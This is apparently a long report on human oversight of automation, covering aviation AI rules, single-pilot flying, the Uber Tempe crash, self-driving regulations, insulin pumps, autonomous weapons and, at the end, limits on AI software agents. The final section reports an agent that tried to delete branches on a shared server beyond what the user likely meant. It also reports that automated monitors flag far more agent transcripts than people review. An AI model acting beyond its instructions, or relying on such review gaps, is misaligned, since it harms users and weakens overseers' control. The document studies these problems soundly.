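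The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) describes two forms of oversight in the proposal. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system alerts her. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system provides the oversight. Both are meant to satisfy the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement.

Neither gives a person much chance to catch an error that the machine has not detected. Someone who waits for an alert depends on the system to detect its own errors. A separate oversight system can catch more, but it has the same limits as any other monitor, and a designer should not give it the credit due to an attentive person just because it is called oversight.

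According to mefby, the proposal would also let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good case for this, since refusing a life-saving system because it sometimes fails can lead to deaths. But the designer would first have to show the benefit, which may be as hard to measure as the failure rate.

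The draft rules are further along but cover less. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 and opened it to public comment for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA says the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the notice prepares for Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

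*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was moving towards those more specific requirements in September 2026. Its timetable runs to 2027. Industry is also writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, which was still a draft in October, with a target date of 31 December 2026 (*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, 2026).

Manufacturers don't have to wait for all of this. EASA already applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design. This lets regulators learn from real cases, but it leaves outsiders with no general rule to examine.

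The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that AI systems are unsuitable for aviation if nobody can understand or track their decisions. This standard would exclude many large neural networks. The association also argues that the label "AI" does not justify a lower standard of control. EASA is more permissive. In its guidance, it accepts that engineers may never fully explain a learned system and tries to limit the remaining risk in other ways.

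In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety has no ranked levels like EASA's. It separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, because engineers can test the first kind in its final form. The FAA plans to begin with low-risk uses and to work within existing certification rules where it can. It also tells engineers not to describe AI as if it were a person, since that can obscure who is responsible. EASA's term "human-AI teaming" is close to the language the FAA wants to avoid.

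Eding Yi, an academic adviser at the University of Hong Kong, argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that regulators have to define what a machine has the authority to do as well as certify it. For example, they have to decide whether an air taxi may choose a new route in flight. EASA's levels describe how much authority a system has without prescribing how much it should have.

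### One pilot in the cockpit

The same question has come up about airline crews. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called *extended minimum-crew operations*. A later step would be *single-pilot operations*, with one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of both, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

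Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* whether the first arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots. They described how two pilots handle a long list of situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, then worked out what would change in each if the second pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

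In the arrangement tested, one pilot was away for 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and be briefed. European guidance already allows pilots to nap in the cockpit, but only for 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

A sleeping pilot is a poor backup in an emergency. *Sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Most pilots in one experiment found it hard to follow a procedure that barred a newly woken pilot from decisions for a fixed time, especially if that pilot was the captain. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask.

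The pilot who flies while the other sleeps may not be alert either. Four-fifths of the crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

A pilot flying alone would have nobody beside her to notice if she fell ill. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to recognise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as well as a person. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but an illness that began at a random moment would then go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. Cargo flights may have no flight attendants.

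A pilot flying alone would also have nobody to check her decisions. In the A350 experiment, one pilot who was dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport for a diversion. Nobody corrected the mistake until the second pilot came back and they went through the decision together. A computer could do the checking for some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no general replacement for cross-checking.

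Toilet breaks are another obstacle. The pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in for the planned 150 minutes, but the average time between breaks is only a little over two hours.

More encouragingly, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so this is weak evidence of how well crews would handle a fire that wakes her. The experiment also had few participants.

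Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety, and EASA accepted this for current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research. The team did not show that the arrangement was more dangerous by any measured amount. It could not judge whether several systems meant to support the lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given it the details. But the people proposing the change have to supply that evidence, and until they do, regulators have good reason to keep the second pilot.

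The safety assessments for existing aircraft would also need review. Many of them give credit for what a two-pilot crew will do after a failure. If one pilot is asleep, some failures now classified as major might need a more severe classification.

### Flying alone from take-off to landing

In a companion report, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) looked at flying the whole trip with one pilot. They found that if the pilot became incapacitated near the ground, the aircraft would have to detect this almost instantly, then take off or land by itself. In practice, it would have to be able to fly without a pilot. The person on board would mostly watch, but would have to make difficult decisions at short notice when something unexpected happened. This is very close to the job that Bainbridge thought people did badly.

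The medical rules for airline pilots show how much depends on the second one. Under the "1% rule", a pilot's chance of incapacitation should be no more than 1% a year. The reasoning behind it is another route to one in a billion:

1. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so 1% a year is about one in a million per hour.
2. Incapacitation is most dangerous near the ground, which is about a tenth of a typical flight. That gives one in 10 million.
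3. The other pilot fails to take over about once in 100 times. That gives one in a billion.

Without a second pilot, the third step disappears and the risk is 100 times as high, unless automation can take over equally well.

American records from the 1980s fit this argument. In all 51 cases where an airline pilot was incapacitated, the other pilot landed safely. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases, all with a single pilot, led to 32 deaths. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a lone pilot who recovers may never report the incident. By the 3 / *n* rule, 51 successes only show that second pilots fail less than about 6% of the time, so they cannot confirm the one-in-100 figure.

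### The case for continuing and the case against

Manufacturers argue that automation already does most of the work in cruise on modern airliners, and that better automation could make up for having one fewer pilot in the cockpit. Airbus's stated aims include detecting drowsiness, reducing workload, helping with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that some can rest, and having one fewer in the cockpit during cruise could reduce the number needed. Each pilot would also get more chances to sleep, though the researchers could not tell whether pilots would be better rested.

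They can also point to small business jets, such as the HondaJet and some Cessna Citations, which regulators already allow one pilot to fly alone. But regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because an accident kills far fewer people, so this precedent is weaker than it looks. The savings are also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours.

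Pilots' unions want at least two pilots at the controls. They argue that two pilots catch each other's mistakes and share the work in an emergency, and that one can take over if the other is incapacitated. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in North America, argued for two pilots in a 2019 paper on the dangers of single-pilot flying. In October 2024 a Turkish Airlines captain died on a flight from Seattle to Istanbul, and his colleagues landed the plane in New York. A third pilot in the cockpit also helped the Lion Air crew that survived a false MCAS activation.

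Both unions and manufacturers have a stake in the outcome, unions in jobs and manufacturers in sales, so the evidence matters more than their assurances. At present it favours the unions. Their best argument is that pilots catch each other's mistakes, which happen even on ordinary flights, and nobody has found a general substitute for this. The risk of a pilot becoming incapacitated is a weaker argument, because incapacitation is rare and a machine might one day detect it.

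The better reason for manufacturers to continue is that the same technology could help two-pilot crews. EASA now plans to develop a "smart cockpit" for normal two-pilot flights, with tools that reduce workload and monitor alertness. It will consider smaller crews only if experience on those flights shows a safety benefit.

Two-pilot flights would be a good place to collect that evidence, because the second pilot is there if the equipment fails. Evidence on subtle incapacitation would come quickly. In the study's survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, though this probably includes severe tiredness. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of such cases, testers would need it to catch about 300 in a row, which would take around 150,000 flight hours. Sudden, complete incapacitation is much rarer. At one case in a million hours, 300 cases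 would take 300 million hours, so regulators would again have to rely on simulation, design assurance and backups for that hazard.

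## How cars, medical devices and weapons set the limit

Aviation regulators can assume that trained professionals supervise the automation. Carmakers sell automation to drivers who may never open the manual, and automated insulin pumps adjust doses while their wearers sleep. Military operators are trained, but an automated weapon can kill people on their own side in seconds. Rules for cars mainly restrict where and how fast the automation may drive. Insulin pumps have limits on how much insulin they may deliver, and American weapons policy mostly concerns how much human judgment goes into using force.

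### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. They are easiest to understand as a division of duties:

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who deals with trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver | The driver |
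| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver, all the time | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | The car | The driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions | The car | The car |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | The car | The car |

A car may steer and brake the same way at Levels 2 and 3, but the driver's role differs. The Star's *UN* (2024) explains that a Level 2 driver has to notice problems herself, while a Level 3 driver may look away but must take over when the car prompts her. The levels don't specify how much warning the Level 3 driver gets or what happens if she doesn't respond.

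### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary, much as a Level 2 driver would. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board. It gives this sequence:

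| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software changed its classification several times, between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
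| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit the woman at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was crossing the road.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. This is the same trade-off that Inagaki and Sheridan analysed for automatic braking. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but the car did not alert her that the delay had begun.

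After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. Uber also kept Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off while Uber's software was driving.

When the delay began, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 22 metres from the woman. If a car at speed *v* brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *s*, its final speed is

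√(*v*² − 2*as*)

Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s². Braking that hard immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But the software also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little.

An attentive driver would have had a much better chance of avoiding the crash. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact. If a driver had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the police thought possible on that road, the car would have stopped in about 170 feet. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

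Uber's procedures told operators to hold their hands just above the wheel and one foot over the brake, but this operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

Uber relied on the operator most during the one second when it had stopped its software from braking. It should have expected some operators to look away, as drivers in the studies of partial automation did. After the crash, Uber let the software brake as hard as its limits permitted even when braking could not prevent a collision, and made Volvo's safety systems available again.

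### A takeover request with a deadline

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed. The driver has to switch the system on. It may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

The original 2020 version of UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, limited speed to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes on its own to reach a safe stopping place.

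When the system can't continue, it hands over in these steps:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or vibration. It also turns off any film or game on its own screens.
2. Within four seconds the request becomes more insistent and, if the car is moving, includes a physical signal such as vibration.
3. The car keeps driving while it waits.
4. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts to stop by itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s².
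5. It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. It does not move off again without the driver, who must restart the engine before using the system again.

A severe failure allows the car to skip the ten-second wait.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about 160 more to stop when braking at 4 m/s². It must cover that distance safely without help, so the regulation requires the system to handle failures as well as normal traffic.

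The driver also has to stay available. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, the car signals her to take over. It must also have detected at least two signs of alertness, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns her, and within 15 seconds it signals her to take over.

Suppose a driver passes out at 130 km/h just after the car has registered these signs. If the car takes the full 30 and 15 seconds, then starts braking ten seconds into the request, it will travel just over two kilometres before it stops. The driver would probably crash at Level 2, but a Level 3 car continues to monitor the road.

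Ten seconds is far too long for an emergency, so the car must brake or swerve without asking. The regulation defines some of the collisions it must avoid. If a slower vehicle cuts in ahead and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid hitting it when the time to collision exceeds

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term corresponds to the distance needed to lose that speed while braking at 6 m/s², and the second leaves about a third of a second to react. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres.

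According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but later provisions allow exceptions. If the driver's own steering or braking would cause an imminent collision, the system may weaken or ignore it. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. These exceptions make sense when the car's sensors are right, but they carry the same risk as the Airbus protections that acted on false data.

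### The 2026 rules for driverless cars

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the automation must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, record safety data and monitor how their cars perform after sale.

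Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the forum amended about 90 other regulations, partly to allow for vehicles without steering wheels or pedals.

The forum adopted two versions because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. The second version is a global technical regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of this regulation asked manufacturers for a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, and did not set a single numerical target. This lets companies use different designs, but regulators have to judge how good the argument is.

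The version of the rules that covers approval before sale cannot take effect before late January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. That version fails if more than a fifth of them object. Early reports had expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

According to the Council of the European Union, the forum might also amend Regulation 157 in June, so its 2023 figures may change. The FIA, an international motoring federation, called the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

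### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures and death within hours. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor, a pump and software in a control loop:

1. The sensor estimates the user's glucose, usually every five minutes.
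2. The software predicts where it is heading, taking recent insulin into account.
3. The software raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin.
4. The next reading shows what has changed, and the loop repeats.

Control-IQ, software that Tandem introduced in the United States around the start of 2020, shows how much such a system may do alone. In its standard mode, it uses the glucose level it predicts for 30 minutes ahead, in milligrams per decilitre:

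| Predicted glucose | What the system does without asking |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops the background flow of insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the user's preset rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Increases it, and can add a correction dose up to once an hour |

The correction dose is 60% of what a standard calculation would give:

dose = 0.6 × (*G* − 110) / *F*

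where *G* is the predicted glucose and *F* is how far one unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose. If *G* is 240 and *F* is 40, the full correction would be 3.25 units, and the system gives 1.95.

The reduction leaves a margin for sensor errors. If the prediction is 20% too high and *G* should be 200, the full correction would be 2.25 units, which is still more than the automatic dose. The margin matters because these systems usually rely on a single sensor, as the original MCAS did.

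Each automatic correction is also limited to 6 units. To limit repeated doses, the system pauses delivery if the user has received half of her usual daily insulin within two hours. For someone who uses 40 units a day, this allows 20 units in two hours, which could be very dangerous if she had not eaten. The limit has to be that high because it includes insulin for large meals. The main protection is that the software cuts the flow as glucose falls, which depends on the sensor.

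An insulin pump's software can reduce insulin delivery more freely than increase it, because insulin keeps working for hours and the pump can't remove it. The user can counter a small overdose by eating sugar, but only if an alarm wakes her or she notices the symptoms.

### Confirming a meal

Most systems still need the user's help with meals. A sugary meal can raise glucose within minutes, while insulin from a pump may take an hour or more to reach its full effect, so software that waits for glucose to rise responds late. The user therefore enters the amount of carbohydrate, and the software proposes a dose for her to confirm. The same device operates at level 5 of the ten-level scale for meals and at about level 7 for corrections.

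A confirmation step catches errors only if the user checks the number. In 2023 Insulet warned users of its Omnipod 5 phone app that the app could drop a decimal point typed at the start of a dose. Someone who typed .5 units could get 5 unless she noticed the mistake before confirming.

If Control-IQ receives no glucose readings for about 20 minutes, it returns to the background insulin rate that the user and her doctor have set. This is a good fallback, since it is how an ordinary pump works. The user still has to respond to alarms, replace a blocked tube and carry spare insulin, because pumps hold only fast-acting insulin and her body runs short within hours if delivery stops.

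The preset rate protects a user who has lost her sensor, but it doesn't help if the pump has no power. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, because the repeated Bluetooth communication drained the pump's battery. Some pumps shut down earlier than users expected, and by mid-April Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate requirements for the three parts, so that users can combine products from different companies:

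- *The sensor* must meet accuracy limits. When it reads below 70, for example, the manufacturer must show that more than 85% of readings are within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement. In the accuracy study, it must never read below 70 when the true level is above 180, or the reverse.
- *The pump* must keep treatment safe if it loses contact with the controller, for example by returning to a preset rate.
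- *The controller* needs clinical evidence from the kinds of people who will use it and a study showing that they can operate it safely. It must also communicate securely and keep a record of important events.

These requirements cover the input, the machine and the user separately, which is more thorough than giving the whole device a level.

### What the trials found

Trials usually report *time in range*, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180. Brown and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Russell and colleagues (2022) tested the iLet in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*. The iLet's users report only whether a meal is about as large as usual, larger or smaller, instead of counting carbohydrates.

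Other systems do not require users to announce meals. Inreda, a Dutch company, received European approval in 2020 for a device that also delivers glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so the device can partly undo its own insulin doses. Blauw and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Fully Closed Loop Glucose Control With a Bihormonal Artificial Pancreas in Adults With Type 1 Diabetes*. Boughton and colleagues (2023) tested a Cambridge system that uses only insulin, in *Fully Closed-Loop Glucose Control Compared With Insulin Pump Therapy*.

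| Trial | People | What users did at meals | Time in range with the system | Time in range with the comparison treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 168 | Entered carbohydrates and confirmed the dose | 71% | 59% |
| Russell and colleagues | 326 | Chose a meal size | 65% | 54% |
| Boughton and colleagues | 26 | Nothing | 50% | 36% |
| Blauw and colleagues | 23 | Nothing | 87% | 54% |

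Every system did better than the treatment it replaced, but the rows can't be used to rank the systems fairly. Boughton and colleagues recruited people whose glucose was already hard to control, and Blauw and colleagues tested each treatment for only two weeks. Still, the results suggest that approval at meals is optional for some users, and that people who often forget to announce meals may be better off without it. Tandem, Insulet and Medtronic have all said they are working on insulin-only systems that don't require users to announce meals.

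The trials provide less evidence about rare harms. In 2016 Bergenstal and colleagues reported no severe episodes of low glucose in 12,389 days of use of the first system sold in the United States (*Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*). By the 3 / *n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as one episode per user every 11 years. In the iLet trial, there were 17.7 severe episodes per 100 people a year with the device and 10.8 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out real harm.

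### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, and its most recent update as of March 2026 was in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

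- A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but a person can stop it.
- An *autonomous* weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* compares the first to having a human "in the loop" and the second to having one "on the loop". These roughly correspond to what this report calls approval and veto.

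The directive allows all three. It leaves "appropriate" undefined so that the amount of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation. An operator may exercise that judgment when she activates a weapon in a particular area, without approving each shot. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or prompt an operator for further instructions.

Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use. They check several things, including testing, the operator's ability to stop the weapon and compliance with the laws of war. The 2023 revision added a flowchart showing which weapons need review and a working group to help, but Breaking Defense found that it imposed no major new limits.

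Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they target objects such as missiles and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how a quick revision would avoid weakening testing or human judgment (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, according to his office. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) confirms that the revision was under way that month.

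NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as a machine that selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Congress might write some of the policy into law. On 10 June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that emphasised human judgment and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A later administration would find a law harder to change than a directive, but Congress would still have to define what "judgment" requires.

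### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as a missile of the kind that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found several causes:

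- The computer's criteria covered radar-seeking missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado matched them.
- The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working, and its crew didn't know.
- The Patriot crew lacked the codes for a second identification method.
- Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had little information from other units.

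The British report describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched the missile themselves. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

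After this, commanders tried to add a check by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered a unit to bring its launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the unit was in automatic mode, the system fired as soon as a launcher was available, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

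The officer had in effect approved an attack without knowing it. Describing the system as suggested earlier would have exposed the problem, because "making a launcher ready" would have appeared under "what starts the action". Preparing to fire and firing should have been separate commands.

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. But the board found that a "largely automatic" protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited the war poorly. It recommended more operator control and better identification and information sharing.

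By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while there were nine missile engagements. If Patriot units shot down one friendly flight in 20,000, they would be expected to destroy two. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports 11 engagements by American units, so two mistakes made up 18% of the total. Settings suited to a heavy missile attack can do serious harm when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

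Hawley, an Army psychologist, traced the mistakes to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. An Army briefing had also found that officers who trained mainly against ballistic missiles had lost some of their skill at following aircraft (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). This loss of skill fits Bainbridge's argument about lost practice.

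After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The Army later added misleading tracks to its training and taught operators to question the system, though Hawley still thought the training was too short. In his experience, officials tended to consider the requirement for human control met as long as somebody was sitting at the console.

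### The school at Minab

The strike on a school at Minab, Iran, raises a different problem, because people chose the targets with help from software. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February. The strike on the school killed about 120 children.

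Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't tell how much the software contributed. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

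If the press reports are right, having a human make the final decision was not enough to catch the error. Even a careful reviewer can miss an error if she checks a target against the old record it came from, just as the controller can when her screen shows the same faulty radar track as her tool. The reviewer needs a recent image or another independent source, and the authority to delay the strike until she has it.

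She would also need time. At a thousand targets in 24 hours, a single team would have 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour. The public reports do not establish how US forces divided the work. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

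Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so it seems not to cover software that only recommends targets. Rules that apply only when a machine fires can therefore miss software that gives people reasons to fire.

### Comparing the limits

A car can usually stop, and an insulin pump can usually return to a preset rate. An air-defence system has no equally safe fallback, since holding fire may let a missile through and firing may destroy a friendly aircraft. This makes it harder to set a fixed limit for weapons, and more important to give operators independent information before an attack begins.

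| Kind of limit | Cars under Regulation 157 | Automated insulin delivery | US weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | Divided roads without pedestrians or cyclists | Anywhere, with recent sensor readings | The time and area the commander intended |
| Size or speed | Up to 130 km/h | Caps on each correction and on total insulin over two hours | No general cap |
| Approval | The driver switches the system on | The user confirms meal doses in most systems, but not corrections | Varies from each target to a whole operation |
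| Who must be ready | A driver who is awake, seated and belted | A user who can respond to alarms and has spare insulin | An operator, for supervised weapons |
| If nobody responds | The car stops | The pump keeps adjusting, or uses the preset rate if it loses the sensor | A Patriot holds fire in semi-automatic mode and fires in automatic mode |
| Main weakness | The car may misread the road while the driver looks away | A faulty sensor or a pump without power | The operator may rely on the same wrong data as the machine |

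## Setting limits for AI agents that act in software

An insulin pump can only change a dose, and a Patriot battery can only fire or hold fire. An AI agent working on a computer can do almost anything that a person could do at the same keyboard. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Most current agents use a language model and work in a loop:

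1. A user gives the agent a goal, such as "fix the login page".
2. The model writes a request to use a tool, including details such as which file to open.
3. An ordinary program checks whether the agent may do this and, if so, runs the request.
4. The program returns the result to the model, which writes its next request or stops.

The tools can edit files, send emails, spend money or change a live website. The model only produces text. A command it writes to delete a database does nothing until the program in step 3 runs it, so that program is a good place to enforce a limit.

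Limiting a software agent is harder than limiting an autopilot for three reasons. The first is that the agent's possible actions are open-ended. Engineers could test the F-16's automatic pull-up repeatedly because it always does the same job. An agent that can type commands can combine them in endless ways, and can also write and run new programs. Nobody can list every harmful combination, so it is safer to list what the agent may do and block everything else.

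Everyday language also makes limits harder to set, because requests can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same software). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

Agents also take far more actions than people can review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts. If each took ten minutes, reading them all would take more than 400 people working full time.

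The last difference helps the designer. A mistake in software, unlike a pilot's bad turn, can often be undone, for example by restoring yesterday's version of a file. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the figure is approximate because a Claude model classified them. But if a program could reliably pick out these actions in advance, people would have less than a hundredth as much to review.

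### Three scales for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs every step to an observer who only watches. Two later proposals add measures these levels leave out. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps the five roles and adds a separate scale for how far the agent's actions reach and how easily someone can undo them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates what an agent can do separately from what its owner permits.

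| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Safin and Balta: the agent's reach | Zheng and colleagues: what the owner permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs each task | Works only with the text it receives | Does a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Uses safe tools on its own machine | Gives advice, and people act on it |
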